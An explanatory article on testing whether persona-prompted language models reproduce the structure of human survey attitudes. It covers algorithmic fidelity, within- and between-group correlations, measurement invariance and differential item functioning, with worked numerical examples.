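# Testing whether persona-prompted language models reproduce the structure of group attitudes

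## Personas, survey answers and the difference between averages and structure

Persona prompting means telling a language model to answer as a person described by, for example, age, sex, education and party. The model's replies to survey questions under one such description make up a synthetic respondent. A few thousand synthetic respondents form a synthetic sample, which has the same format as the data file of an ordinary opinion poll. Social scientists use synthetic samples to try out questionnaires and hypotheses before paying for fieldwork, and several companies now sell access to them, as Kutzner, Kacperski and colleagues (2026) note in *Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research*.

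The natural check on such a sample is to compare its average answers with those of real people. Survey researchers usually also want to know how much members of a group disagree and which opinions go together. Republicans may on average favour both lower taxes and tighter borders, though some want one without the other. A synthetic sample can get both averages right and contain no such people. It would then fail to reproduce the *response structure*, which is how answers vary and go together across questions, within and between groups.

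Response structure also matters for the design of AI systems. Pluralistic alignment aims to make these systems represent or serve people with differing values, rather than one average view. In *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026) argue that a representative model has to capture how opinions relate to one another as well as how many people hold each of them.

### From a real respondent to a synthetic answer

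Suchecki and Florès (2026) print their full prompt in *Answering the persona, not the person*. They turned 14,000 participants in the European Social Survey, 500 from each of 28 countries, into personas. Each persona is a list of 31 attributes: the person's country, nine facts about their circumstances, and 21 personal values with the rating they gave each one. The printed example describes a 47-year-old woman from a town in Poland, in paid work, with 14 years of education, who rated "following rules" as "Like me". The list is followed by a single question, such as how worried she is about climate change, with five answer options and an instruction to return only the chosen one. A short program converts the reply into the survey's numeric code. Suchecki and Florès asked 15 questions per persona, which yielded about 210,000 answers from each of two models, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and OpenAI's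 GPT-5-mini. Each answer could be compared with the one the real participant had given.

Each question went to the model in a separate call that did not include the earlier questions or answers. Once the persona text is fixed, the answers are therefore independent of each other, and all the correlation in the finished data has to come from differences between persona descriptions. Real respondents also differ in ways the profile omits (a spell of unemployment, a devout grandmother, a favourite newspaper), and some of these differences push several answers in the same direction.

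*The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025) examines four other choices researchers make: which model to use, what temperature (how much randomness enters the choice of words) or reasoning effort to set, how much demographic detail to include, and how to sample answers on a scale.

### Silicon sampling and algorithmic fidelity

*Out of One, Many* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2022) introduced the method under the name silicon sampling. The study used OpenAI's GPT-3, a base model, meaning one trained only to predict text. Most models in use today have also had preference tuning, which trains them towards answers that people or a reward model prefer, so findings about GPT-3 may not apply to them.

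Silicon sampling began as the answer to a sampling problem. The people who write on the internet are not a cross-section of any electorate, and a model trained on their text will not produce one unprompted. Argyle and colleagues therefore took the mix of people from a proper survey and asked the model only for the opinions. If V is a vote and B a personal backstory, then

P(V) = Σ P(V | B) · P(B), summed over all backstories.

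The American National Election Studies (ANES), a long-running academic survey, supplied P(B), and GPT-3 supplied P(V | B). The correction works only if the model's P(V | B) is right. The paper calls this property *algorithmic fidelity* and defines it as the degree to which relationships between ideas, attitudes and social contexts in the model mirror those in human subgroups. It sets four criteria. Human readers should be unable to tell the model's texts from human ones, and they should be able to infer the persona from the texts. The answers should follow naturally from the prompt. Finally, the data should show the same relationships between ideas, demographics and behaviour as comparable human data. Because of this last criterion, "pattern correspondence", the claim for silicon sampling was from the start about structure as well as averages.

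The evidence for it was good overall but weak for pure independents. In a simulation of presidential votes, 39.1 per cent of the silicon sample backed Mitt Romney in 2012, against 40.4 per cent of the survey's respondents. Across individuals, the simulated and real votes correlated at 0.90 in 2012, 0.92 in 2016 and 0.94 in 2020. The correlation was 0.99 or higher for strong partisans in every year, but for pure independents, whose backstories named no party, it was 0.31, 0.41 and then 0.02. Argyle and colleagues reply, fairly, that political scientists also find independents hard to predict. Still, most of the high overall correlation came from the difference between the parties.

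A further study tested pattern correspondence. The researchers wrote a mock interview containing eleven of a respondent's real answers, covering topics from age and race to church attendance and party, and had GPT-3 supply the twelfth. They repeated this for every question and for 4,270 respondents, then compared the associations between answers in the human and GPT-3 data using Cramér's V, a measure for categorical answers that runs from 0 (no association) to 1. On average, GPT-3's values were only 0.026 below the human ones, partly because errors in opposite directions cancelled out. For example, when GPT-3 supplied church attendance, the association between attendance and ideology was 0.07, compared with 0.28 in the human data, while the association between attendance and discussing politics was 0.18, compared with 0.01.

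The design also made the task easier for the model by showing it eleven of the person's real answers, often including party, ideology and vote. An appendix repeats the comparison using only generated answers and finds a very similar pattern, but the prompt for each one still contained real answers. Most later studies supply a demographic sketch instead, and generating a whole questionnaire from a sketch is harder than completing a real person's.

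### A ladder of fidelity

"The model reproduces public opinion" can mean several things, and it helps to put them in order from the least demanding to the most.

1. *Item means.* The average answer to each question matches the human average.
2. *Marginal distributions.* The answers to each question spread over its options as human answers do. An average of 3 on a five-point scale can come from everyone choosing 3, or from half choosing 1 and half choosing 5.
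3. *Variance within groups.* Members of one group differ from each other as much as real members do. A sample could match the national distribution with every Democrat at one end of the scale and every Republican at the other.
4. *Correlations between items.* Knowing a person's answer to one question helps to predict the answer to another, to the same extent as among humans.
5. *Latent factors.* A latent factor is an unobserved trait or attitude, such as trust in other people, that researchers assume in order to explain why answers to several questions are correlated. Here the same factors have to account for the synthetic answers, and each question has to relate to its factor as it does among people, which takes formal tests of measurement invariance to establish.

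Kutzner and colleagues have published a similar scheme with four diagnostic levels: location, dispersion, response process and structure. The response-process level tests whether personas react to wording and question order as people do. Question order can change correlations substantially. In an older experiment that Kutzner and colleagues cite, people rated their satisfaction with life in general and with one part of it, and the two ratings correlated at about 0.32 in one order and 0.67 in the other. The human correlation therefore depends partly on the questionnaire, and a persona that receives each question in a fresh call cannot show an order effect. Kutzner and colleagues also want every level checked within each subgroup, since errors in different groups can cancel in the total. They count a structure cleaner than the human one as a failure.

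A model that matches simple features of human survey answers, such as averages, may still fail to reproduce their structure. *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (2026) reports that personas brought the distribution of answers closer to the human one in most subject areas, but recovery of the clusters found among real respondents stayed near zero in all of them. This matters in practice to anyone who combines several questions into a score. In *Plausible but Not Valid*, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) point out that a synthetic sample with correct item means but incorrect covariances still produces false positives in analyses that use such scores.

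The rungs are also not strictly cumulative. In the mock interviews with GPT-3, the associations were roughly right on average, but several of the marginal distributions were badly wrong. For example, 52 per cent of the simulated voters chose "someone else" over Clinton and Trump, against 8 per cent of the real ones, and 97 per cent of the simulated sample was white, against 80 per cent of the real one. Williams and colleagues found a similar reversal when they compared persona prompting with a model fine-tuned on text from each demographic group. The fine-tuned model came closer on marginal distributions and persona prompting came somewhat closer on correlations, though both were far off. Researchers therefore have to measure each rung separately.

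### How correct averages produce correlations that are too strong

Variance within groups and correlations between items are linked by an identity from probability theory, the law of total covariance. For answers X and Y to two questions, and a group G to which each respondent belongs,

Cov(X,Y) = E[Cov(X,Y|G)] + Cov(E[X|G], E[Y|G]).

The first term is the within-group covariance, averaged over the groups. It measures whether members who score above their own group's average on X also tend to score above it on Y. The second is the between-group covariance, which measures whether groups with a high average on X also tend to have a high average on Y. Variances split the same way, since a variance is the covariance of an answer with itself.

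Suppose two groups of equal size have averages of +0.5 and −0.5 on both questions, and that among humans the variance within each group is 0.75 and the covariance 0.15. The between-group variance of each question and the between-group covariance are both 0.25. Suppose also that a model reproduces the group averages perfectly, but that its synthetic respondents hardly differ from others in their group (variance 0.10) and their remaining differences on the two questions are uncorrelated (covariance 0).

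| | Humans | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Variance within groups | 0.75 | 0.10 |
| Variance between groups | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Total variance | 1.00 | 0.35 |
| Covariance within groups | 0.15 | 0 |
| Covariance between groups | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Total covariance | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Overall correlation | 0.40 | 0.71 |

The overall correlation is the total covariance divided by the total variance (the two questions have the same variance here). Every average in the model's data is correct, and its covariance is *lower* than in the human data, but its correlation is nearly twice as strong. This is because the model's data lacks the individual differences that weaken the human correlation, so the difference between the two groups makes up a larger share of the total variance.

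The overall correlation is an unreliable test because a model can match the human figure even if its opinions are uncorrelated within each group. When the model's within-group covariance is zero and its within-group variance equals the human value of 0.75, the overall correlation is 0.25, which is too weak. If that variance is halved to 0.375, the correlation rises to 0.25 divided by 0.625, or 0.40, which is exactly the human figure.

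Argyle and colleagues ran what amounts to a test of the mechanism, though for another purpose. They repeated the mock interviews at a temperature of 0.001, where the model almost always gives its single most probable answer and so loses most of its random variation. At the usual setting of 0.7 the associations had been slightly too weak. At 0.001 they were too strong, by 0.059 on average and by 0.70 in the worst case. (GPT-3 also declared every respondent white, which forced the researchers to drop race from the comparison.)

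Later models show the imbalance without any such adjustment. Suchecki and Florès measured how much of the variance in answers to a question could be predicted from the persona, on a scale where the variance of human answers is 1. For humans the predictable part was 0.19, and the other 0.81 came from differences between people with similar profiles. For Gemini the predictable part was 0.62 and the rest about 0.25; for GPT-5-mini, 0.47 and 0.15. The worked example, if anything, understates the error in these models, because it assumes that the differences between groups are the right size. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) reports that the gap between Democrats and Republicans in the United States was also too wide, and the spread within each party mostly too narrow. Party explained between 2.5 and 7.6 times as much of the variance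 as it does among people. OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Sol was the most extreme model on every statistic, even though it answered all of a persona's questions in one call and could in principle have related one answer to another.

### Two meanings of "group-level structure"

"Group-level structure" can mean the correlations between survey answers across the members of one group or across the averages of several groups. The law of total covariance has a term for each, and the two sets of correlations need not be similar.

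In 1950, the sociologist Robinson demonstrated this in *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals*, using the 1930 United States census. The percentage of Black residents and the percentage of people unable to read correlated at 0.946 across the nine census divisions, but being Black and being illiterate correlated at 0.203 across individuals. Immigrants were somewhat more often illiterate than the native-born (a correlation of 0.118), yet the divisions with more immigrants had less illiteracy (−0.619). The correlation between race and illiteracy also depends on how people are grouped, falling from 0.946 across divisions to 0.773 across states.

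Robinson also gave the exact relation between these quantities. Where the groups account for the same share *s* of the variance in both answers, it reduces to a weighted average:

overall correlation = *s* × (correlation of group averages) + (1 − *s*) × (correlation within groups).

In the worked example there are only two groups, so the correlation between their averages is 1 for both the humans and the model. The within-group correlation is 0.20 for the humans and 0 for the model. The overall correlations differ mainly because the weight *s* is 0.25 for the humans and 0.71 for the model. Three research teams could therefore reach different conclusions from the same synthetic data. A team that correlated group averages would find that the model matched the humans perfectly, a team that looked within the groups would find no structure, and a team that pooled all respondents would find too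 much.

Values researchers have long faced this problem. Geert Hofstede's four dimensions of national culture describe differences between countries. Fischer, Vauclair and colleagues note in *Are individual-level and country-level value structures different?* that Hofstede found no matching dimensions among individuals. A model could therefore place countries correctly on these dimensions and still fail to reproduce which values go together in individual citizens.

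Some studies of synthetic respondents correlate group averages, and others correlate individual respondents' answers. Williams and colleagues computed the average answer of each of ten groups, including women, Germans and conservatives, and correlated those averages across questions from the World Values Survey. They had little choice, because they drew 500 separate answers to each question and had no respondents linking the answers to different questions. They note that having the model answer each question in light of its earlier answers would produce complete respondents, which would allow correlations at the individual level. Their groups also overlap (a conservative German woman belongs to three of them), so their correlations do not correspond exactly to the between-group term above.

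Barrie and Cerina (2026), in *Synthetic personas distort the structure of human belief systems*, studied individuals instead. They compared 28 models with the 2024 General Social Survey, an American survey of attitudes, and measured *constraint*, the degree to which a person's opinion on one issue predicts their opinions on others. They measured it both across all respondents and with the persona's traits held fixed, which roughly separates the overall correlation from the correlation within groups. Holding the traits fixed lowered constraint far more for the models than for the humans, as one would expect if a model's opinions were connected mostly through the persona description.

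## What equal measurement between people and personas would require

Two opinions may correlate more strongly among personas than among people because the personas differ more in the attitude behind both opinions, because their answers follow that attitude more closely, or because their answers contain less random variation. A table of correlations cannot show which of these explanations applies. Psychologists have long had the same difficulty when comparing questionnaire results across countries or languages, and researchers now use their methods on synthetic respondents.

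### The factor model and measurement invariance

Leitgöb, Seddig and colleagues (2022), in *Measurement invariance in the social sciences*, take attitudes to immigration as their example. Respondents rate how far they agree that the country should welcome immigrants, support them on arrival and encourage them to come. All three answers reflect one attitude that nobody observes directly. For a single question, the factor model is

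X = ν + λη + ε,

where X is the answer as a number and η is the respondent's position on the latent factor. The intercept ν is the expected answer of someone whose position is zero. The loading λ is the number of scale points by which the expected answer rises when the factor rises by one unit. The error ε covers everything else that affects this one answer, such as a misread word or a view on this question alone.

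Let the factor have mean α and variance ψ, let the error have variance θ, and let the errors on different questions be unrelated. Then

mean of X = ν + λα

variance of X = λ²ψ + θ

covariance of X₁ and X₂ = λ₁λ₂ψ.

The intercept affects only the mean, so an intercept that is too low can offset a loading that is too high, leaving the average answer correct but the covariances wrong.

The standard definition of equal measurement comes from Meredith (1993), in *Measurement Invariance, Factor Analysis and Factorial Invariance*. Measurement invariance holds if, for every position on the factor and every group g,

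F(X | η, g) = F(X | η),

where F is the distribution of answers. In other words, once the latent attitude is known, the group gives no further information about the answer. When researchers compare people with personas, g is the source of the answer. A person and a persona who are equally favourable to immigration must then have the same probability of choosing each answer option.

Leitgöb and colleagues stress that invariance makes scores comparable but does not require groups to have equal averages. Germans can be more favourable to immigration than Americans on an invariant scale, as long as a German and an American with the same attitude answer alike.

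### Four steps of multi-group factor analysis

The usual test is multi-group confirmatory factor analysis. The researcher decides in advance which questions depend on which factor, sets all other loadings to zero and fits this model to both groups at once. Then, step by step, the researcher forces one more kind of parameter to be equal in the two groups. An added constraint cannot improve the fit, so the result depends on how much the fit worsens.

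| Step | What the researcher holds equal | What failure means |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which questions belong to which factor | The answers do not group in the same way |
| Metric | Also the loadings | Some questions reflect the attitude more strongly in one source |
| Scalar | Also the intercepts | At the same attitude, one source gives higher answers to some questions |
| Strict | Also the error variances | Answers scatter more widely around their expected value in one source |

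The analysis ends if the configural step fails. If questions about immigration and crime form one factor among personas and two among people, the two groups share no factor whose loadings could be compared. Hayduk (2016), in *Improving measurement-invariance assessments*, complains that researchers seldom test the configural model properly. This matters because the later steps measure only the change in fit, so a configural model that fits poorly can still pass them all.

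Each further step permits more comparisons. Metric invariance lets a researcher compare how the attitude covaries with something else, such as age, but comparing average attitudes requires scalar invariance. *Measurement Equivalence/Invariance* (Cheung, 2025) derives the reason from the equation for the mean. If loadings and intercepts are equal across two groups, the difference between their mean answers to any question is that question's loading, λ, times the difference in their average attitudes, so every question gives the same estimate of the difference in attitudes. If the intercepts are unequal, the estimate depends on the question.

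Methodologists disagree about whether the strict step is necessary. Wu, Li and Zumbo regard strict invariance as a condition for any comparison of constructs, and Meredith argued that fairness in selection tests requires it, but many applied studies stop at the scalar step. Synthetic data should be tested at all four steps, because people who use the data mostly analyse the raw answers, and too small an error variance inflates the correlations between questions even when every loading is correct.

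The oldest measure of fit is the chi-square statistic, which grows with sample size, so even trivial differences count as misfit in large surveys. Researchers now usually use two other indices as well. The comparative fit index (CFI) measures how much better the model fits than one in which all questions are unrelated, with 1 as a perfect score. The root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA) measures misfit relative to the model's complexity, with 0 as a perfect score. Cheung and Rensvold proposed in 2002 that a step passes if the CFI falls by no more than 0.01. Chen added in 2007 that the RMSEA should rise by no more than 0.015. *In Silico Development of Psychometric Scales* (Cipriani, Okopnyi and colleagues, 2025) uses Chen's limits to compare British survey participants with GPT-4o-mini personas.

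Cheung's worked example applies the rule to artificial data for seven European regions, with 400 respondents each and 13 questions on work–life conflict, engagement and well-being. The CFI was 0.943 at the configural step, 0.938 at the metric step and 0.910 at the scalar step. The fall of 0.005 at the metric step is acceptable, but the fall of 0.028 at the scalar step is too large. Cheung then dropped 8 of the 60 equality constraints on the intercepts, which reduced the scalar fall to 0.008. This is *partial* scalar invariance, in which most intercepts are equal and the analysis identifies the exceptions.

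The limits are conventions. *Structural Validity and Measurement Invariance of the Scale of Oral Health Outcomes*, which tests a dental questionnaire, notes that experts do not agree on the best indices or the cut-offs. A fall of 0.009 and a fall of 0.011 are practically the same result, so a study should report the values as well as whether they fall within the limits.

### Answers in ordered categories

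The factor model treats X as a continuous quantity, but a survey answer is usually one of a few ordered options. A common solution is to assume that each answer reflects a continuous tendency to agree, which *thresholds* divide into the available options. A question with five options has four thresholds, and a respondent whose tendency lies above the highest one chooses "strongly agree". Thresholds can also differ between sources. A persona might need a stronger attitude than a person before it gives an extreme answer.

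Invariance testing then has an extra kind of parameter, and *Does strict invariance matter?* explains that published procedures order the steps differently. Wu and Estabrook's sequence starts with the configural model, then adds equal thresholds, loadings, intercepts and finally error variances. *Psychometric properties and population norms of the Brief Symptom Inventory-18 (BSI-18)* follows this sequence with German survey data. Stable thresholds require someone in every group to have chosen every option, and so few Germans reported the more severe symptoms that the researchers could divide the sample into only two age groups. Synthetic samples have the same problem whenever a language model avoids the ends of the scale. Cipriani and colleagues instead treated five- and seven-point answers as continuous and used an estimator that tolerates non-normal data. This is simpler, but differences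 in thresholds may then show up as differences in loadings or intercepts.

### A worked example with equal means and unequal loadings

Take a question on a five-point scale about welcoming immigrants. Among people the intercept is 3.0 and the loading 0.6. Among personas the intercept is 2.85 and the loading 0.9. The factor has a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 1 in both. The average answers are

people: 3.0 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 3.3

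personas: 2.85 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 3.3.

Comparing averages reveals no error, but the covariance between this question and another with the same values is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 among people and 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 among personas. If the error variance is 0.64 for both, the correlations are 0.36 and 0.56.

The subgroup averages are also wrong. At a factor score of 2, the expected answer is 4.2 for a person and 4.65 for a persona; at −1, it is 2.4 and 1.95. Two parties whose average attitudes differ by one unit will be 0.6 points apart in the human data and 0.9 in the synthetic data. This doesn't show in the overall average because the two lines cross at a factor score of 0.5.

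A metric invariance test will detect the error only if other questions on the scale behave differently. A latent factor has no natural unit, so researchers have to choose one, for instance by setting one loading to 1. If *every* question had the persona values above, 2.85 + 0.9η could be rewritten as 3.0 + 0.6η*, where η* = 1.5η − 0.25. The rescaled factor η* still has a mean of 0.5, but its variance is 2.25. The same answers would fit a model in which personas respond to the questions exactly as people do but hold more varied attitudes. Loadings and intercepts would appear equal, and the whole discrepancy would appear in the factor variance.

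### Factor variances and correlations need their own test

Measurement invariance constrains how answers depend on latent attitudes, but not how those attitudes vary or correlate. A synthetic sample can therefore pass all four steps even if its latent attitudes have the wrong variances and correlations.

For example, suppose one set of questions measures economic conservatism and another measures cultural conservatism. Among both people and personas, each factor has a variance of 1 and all loadings are 0.6. The two factors correlate at 0.3 among people and at 0.8 among personas. The covariance between an economic and a cultural question is then 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.11 in the human data and 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.29 in the synthetic data. The questions relate to the factors in the same way in both groups, but economic and cultural views are much more strongly correlated among personas, so far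 too few personas will combine left-wing economic views with traditional cultural ones.

To detect this, the researcher first establishes metric invariance, which *Societal individualism–collectivism and uncertainty avoidance as cultural moderators* describes as the precondition for comparing factor variances and relationships. The researcher then constrains the factor variances and covariances to be equal across groups and measures how much the fit worsens. Variances and correlations need to be checked separately, because covariances can match even when a variance is too large and the correlation is too weak.

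Cross-national researchers often have no reason to expect factor variances and correlations to be equal across countries, since attitudes may really be more varied or more loosely connected in one country than in another. A synthetic sample, however, is supposed to copy a particular human population, so its factor means, variances and correlations should all match that population's. Faithful simulation is therefore a stricter standard than measurement invariance. As with raw correlations, researchers should also compare these quantities within each demographic group.

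### Differential item functioning

Multi-group factor analysis tests a whole scale, whereas methods for detecting differential item functioning (DIF) examine one question at a time. A question shows DIF when people from different groups who have the same level of the latent attitude tend to answer it differently. Researchers can't observe that attitude directly, so they usually match respondents on the *rest score*, the sum of a respondent's answers to all the other questions on the scale.

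For ordered answers the standard tool is ordinal logistic regression:

log [P(X ≥ k) / P(X < k)] = aₖ + b₁S + b₂G + b₃(S × G).

S is the matching score, G is 0 for a person and 1 for a persona, and k runs over the answer options above the lowest. The researcher fits the equation with S alone, then adds G, and then their product. If adding G improves the fit, the question has *uniform* DIF, meaning the odds of a higher answer differ between personas and people by the same factor at every score. If adding the product improves the fit further, the DIF is *non-uniform*, meaning the size of the gap depends on the score. The question about welcoming immigrants in the worked example has non-uniform DIF, since personas answer lower than people with the same attitude on one side of 0.5 and higher on the other.

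The Mantel–Haenszel method is simpler and needs answers in two categories, such as agree and disagree. The researcher sorts respondents into bands with similar matching scores. In each band, A people agree and B disagree, C personas agree and D disagree, and N is the total. The common odds ratio is

sum of (A × D / N) ÷ sum of (B × C / N).

Suppose that, among respondents with the same score, 60 of 100 people and 80 of 100 personas agree with an item. The odds of agreeing are 60 to 40, or 1.5, for people and 80 to 20, or 4, for personas. The ratio of these odds is 1.5 / 4 = 0.375, where 1 would mean no DIF. The Educational Testing Service (ETS) multiplies the natural logarithm of this ratio by −2.35 to get a "delta", which is about 2.3 here. ETS counts an absolute value of 1.5 or more as large if it is also statistically reliable.

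The odds ratio averages over the bands, so it can miss non-uniform DIF. If personas agree too rarely at low scores and too often at high scores, the two errors may cancel and leave a ratio close to 1.

In *Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning*, Zeinfeld, Strugatski and colleagues (2026) tried both methods on exam questions with right and wrong answers. They compared students' answers with 120 answer sheets, 20 from each of six chatbots, on a chemistry test and a university entrance exam. To check the methods, they also did 50 placebo runs per exam, replacing the chatbots with random samples of students so that every flagged question was a false alarm. The Mantel–Haenszel method flagged scattered questions on both exams, some in up to a tenth of the runs. Logistic regression, combined with a minimum effect size, flagged none on the entrance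 exam but repeatedly flagged three on the chemistry test, all of which correlated at 0.11 or less with the rest of the test. Zeinfeld and colleagues therefore recommend logistic regression for questions that correlate at 0.20 or more with the score on the rest of the test.

Their exams had 22 and 40 questions, but many attitude scales have four or five, so matching on the rest score is much cruder. Two respondents with equal rest scores may then differ considerably in the underlying attitude, and this difference can be mistaken for DIF.

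### Anchor items and shifts that nobody can detect

Matching works only if the matching score is free of DIF. Researchers therefore look for *anchor items*, questions they can trust to work the same way in both groups. Factor analysis has the same requirement, because the question that fixes the factor's unit and origin serves as an anchor. If the anchor is biased, sound questions can appear biased in the opposite direction.

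Researchers have little basis for choosing anchors for personas in advance, and statistical searches for them have limits. The most common search repeatedly frees the equality constraint that most harms the fit. Cheung points out that each step assumes all the remaining constraints are correct, so the search can identify the wrong questions as biased when more than one is biased. The alignment method looks for the solution with the smallest differences overall, but according to Cheung it is reliable only if at most a quarter of the questions are biased. His own approach uses each question in turn as the anchor and looks for a set of questions that are consistent with one another.

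A shift in every question defeats all of these methods. Suppose that all loadings are 0.6 and that personas answer each question 0.3 points higher than people with the same attitude. Their expected answer is

ν + 0.3 + 0.6η = ν + 0.6(η + 0.5).

The right-hand side describes personas who answer exactly as people do but whose attitude is 0.5 units higher. Both descriptions fit the data equally well, so every question passes the test for equal measurement, and the shift appears as a difference in average attitude. The same happens whenever each question's shift is proportional to its loading.

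Reverse-worded questions help against one common cause, a tendency to agree with anything. This tendency raises agreement with both "we should welcome immigrants" and "we should admit fewer immigrants". A change in attitude could not raise both, because the two questions have loadings of opposite sign. The precaution is worth taking because Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023), in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, found this tendency in all three language models they tested. Comparing factor means adds further protection, because if the personas are copies of a human sample, any difference in average attitude is an error, whatever its cause.

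### Comparing people with personas and comparing groups with groups

Researchers use these tests in two designs. They can compare people with personas of the same description, such as Polish women with simulated Polish women. Or they can check whether differences between human groups, such as women and men, reappear between the corresponding persona groups.

Cipriani and colleagues tested for invariance between real and simulated participants, and also between simulated men and simulated women. They counted invariance between the simulated men and women as a success because researchers could then compare the two directly. It does allow that comparison, but it is weak evidence of fidelity, because a language model that ignored the word "woman" in the prompt would pass perfectly. Real women and men with the same general attitude sometimes answer a particular question differently. For example,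 women who trust other people as much as men do may still be less likely to say they feel safe walking alone at night. A faithful synthetic sample should reproduce that difference, so researchers have to measure it among real people too.

With answers from all four groups, one regression covers both designs:

log odds of a higher answer = aₖ + b₁S + b₂(persona) + b₃(woman) + b₄(persona × woman).

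The coefficient b₂ is the difference between simulated men and real men at the same score, b₃ is the difference between real women and real men, and b₄ measures how far the personas distort that gender difference. If b₃ is −0.5 and b₄ is +0.5, the synthetic data show no gender difference, but if both are −0.5, the difference is twice as large as it is among real people.

The two designs can give opposite results. When b₂ is large and b₄ is zero, personas of both sexes answer too high by the same amount. The level of opinion is then wrong, but a researcher could still use the data to measure the gap between women and men. If simulated women instead answer too high and simulated men too low, the errors can cancel in a pooled comparison of people and personas, even though the gap between the sexes is badly wrong.

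The same reasoning applies to factor correlations. If economic and cultural conservatism are more strongly correlated in one human group than in another, a faithful persona sample should reproduce that difference. Testing this requires estimating the correlation separately for each group in both the human and persona data.

### Pitfalls

The size of a synthetic sample is arbitrary, so significance tests are easy to manipulate, even by accident. In the Mantel–Haenszel example, 60 per cent of people and 80 per cent of personas agreed. With 10 respondents on each side, the difference is far from significant. With 100 it is significant at the 1 per cent level, and with 1,000 the p-value is practically zero. The odds ratio is 0.375 at all three sample sizes. Researchers should therefore report effect sizes and use about as many personas as people. Generating more personas does not reduce the uncertainty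 in the human data, and repeated answers from one persona description are not independent respondents. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, who audited 37 language models on 68 questions, sensibly report how their overall score changes with the number of synthetic respondents.

How researchers combine the answers can also change the result. Cipriani and colleagues gave the language model each questionnaire in three differently worded prompts and averaged the three answers to each question. Averaging three independent draws cuts their random variance to a third, so some of the difference in variance between the real and simulated data may come from the averaging. That would also affect the strict step.

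Answers that hardly vary are a more basic obstacle. If every synthetic respondent answers a question identically, that question cannot correlate with any other, and the researcher has to leave it out of the factor analysis. The analysis then covers only questions on which the language model's answers varied, so a good result is weak evidence about the full scale. Researchers should count the excluded questions and treat them as failures to reproduce variance.

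Sometimes the estimation itself fails. The software searches step by step for the best parameter values, and it may never converge on a solution, or it may reach an impossible one, such as a negative error variance (a "Heywood case"). Cipriani and colleagues had to discard one strict model for this reason. Sühr and colleagues had the same trouble in 2023 with the Big Five Inventory-2 (BFI-2), a 60-question personality test. The factor model that best suits human answers, which has three facets for each trait and a separate factor for the tendency to agree, did not converge for any of their language models. Such a failure suggests that the factor model does not suit the data, but it does not show which parameter differs, and small samples or near-constant answers can also cause it.

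A reliability coefficient such as Cronbach's alpha, which rises with the average correlation between questions, cannot replace a test of structure. Sühr and colleagues obtained acceptable alpha values of 0.70 or more for all three language models, even though the factor models needed to interpret alpha fitted badly.

Human data do not always fit well either. In the 2023 study, a five-factor model of human answers to a related personality questionnaire had a CFI of 0.71, far below the 0.95 that the researchers regarded as acceptable. A poor fit among personas therefore does not prove that they differ from people. Since no synthetic data fitted any of the models acceptably, Sühr and colleagues could not run a multi-group analysis, so they inferred the lack of invariance from separate analyses.

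Human groups also fail invariance tests when compared with each other. Yang and Ma (2026), in *Reconsidering Global Comparisons of Scientist Trustworthiness*, reanalysed a survey of 69,534 people in 68 countries and regions. Metric invariance held, but scalar invariance did not, and a model with partial invariance failed to converge. They then rescored the countries and regions with the alignment method, which worked for only two of the scale's four factors. The new ranking correlated at 0.97 with the original, though 62 of the 68 places changed position, typically by three ranks.

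Survey methodologists disagree about how much such failures matter. As Yang and Ma recount, Welzel and colleagues think the problem is overstated and that comparisons can be valid without full equivalence. Meuleman and colleagues reply that unequal measurement can distort averages, rankings and associations in ways that look like real differences. This dispute is a reason not to demand perfect invariance from a synthetic sample.

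A fairer standard is a human-to-human benchmark, the score from comparing one human sample with another. The researcher can run the same test on two halves of a survey, or on two surveys of the same population, and see how much the fit falls or how many questions show DIF. If CFI falls by 0.004 at the scalar step between two samples of Americans but by 0.05 between Americans and their personas, the questionnaire is unlikely to explain the larger drop. The placebo runs of Zeinfeld and colleagues were a benchmark of this kind for exam questions.

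### The objection to giving language models human tests

Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that human tests are unsuitable for evaluating AI and that the field should develop its own. On this view, a psychological test is an instrument calibrated on a particular population. A heart-rate monitor attached to a robot arm may display a number, but a reading of zero would not mean that the robot had died. Similarly, a language model's score for extraversion need not measure extraversion.

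The argument is that the loadings and intercepts come from human samples and may not hold for a language model. Even if they did, the trait itself might not apply to one, because personality psychologists define personality by differences in how people think, feel and behave. Without evidence that language models have corresponding states, the test may have nothing to measure.

The paper illustrates the difference in loadings with a BFI-2 statement about being inventive and finding clever ways to do things, which is meant to measure open-mindedness. In a sample of 470 people, the statement's loading on that trait was 0.60, and its loadings on the other four traits were all 0.22 or less. When GPT-4 took the whole test 100 times, at a temperature of 1 and without a persona, the statement loaded 0.25 on open-mindedness and 0.24 on neuroticism. Squaring the loadings gives the share of variance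 in the answers that open-mindedness explains, which is 36 per cent for people and about 6 per cent for GPT-4. The researchers also had to drop 18 of the 60 questions because GPT-4 gave the same answer every time.

This is good evidence against reading GPT-4's score as a measure of open-mindedness, but it has little bearing on persona samples. All 100 runs used the same prompt, so the answers varied only through random sampling and its effect on later answers in the same run. Nothing in the design would make GPT-4 more open-minded in one run than in another. A hundred questionnaires from one person would probably not show the five-factor structure of a population either. The estimates are also rough, since a loading of 0.25 from 100 runs has a margin of error of at least 0.2. They come from principal components, which summarise the variance of the answers without separating out error. The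 same group's 2023 experiments are more relevant because they used personas, and the human structure did not appear in those results either.

The 2026 paper also explains why similar averages prove little about personality. On the BFI-2's five-point scale, human averages for the five traits lie between 2.89 and 3.66. Many of the statements are reverse-worded, and the scoring turns a 4 on those into a 2. A respondent who answered 4 to every statement without reading it would therefore score 3, an ordinary human result, on any trait with equal numbers of both kinds.

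Researchers who do attribute personality traits to language models have sometimes avoided factor analysis too. *Personality Traits in Large Language Models (2023)* judged conventional factor analysis unsuitable for checking structure and suggested tests designed for language models. But an exploratory analysis in the paper found clearer signs of the expected five factors in larger and instruction-tuned models.

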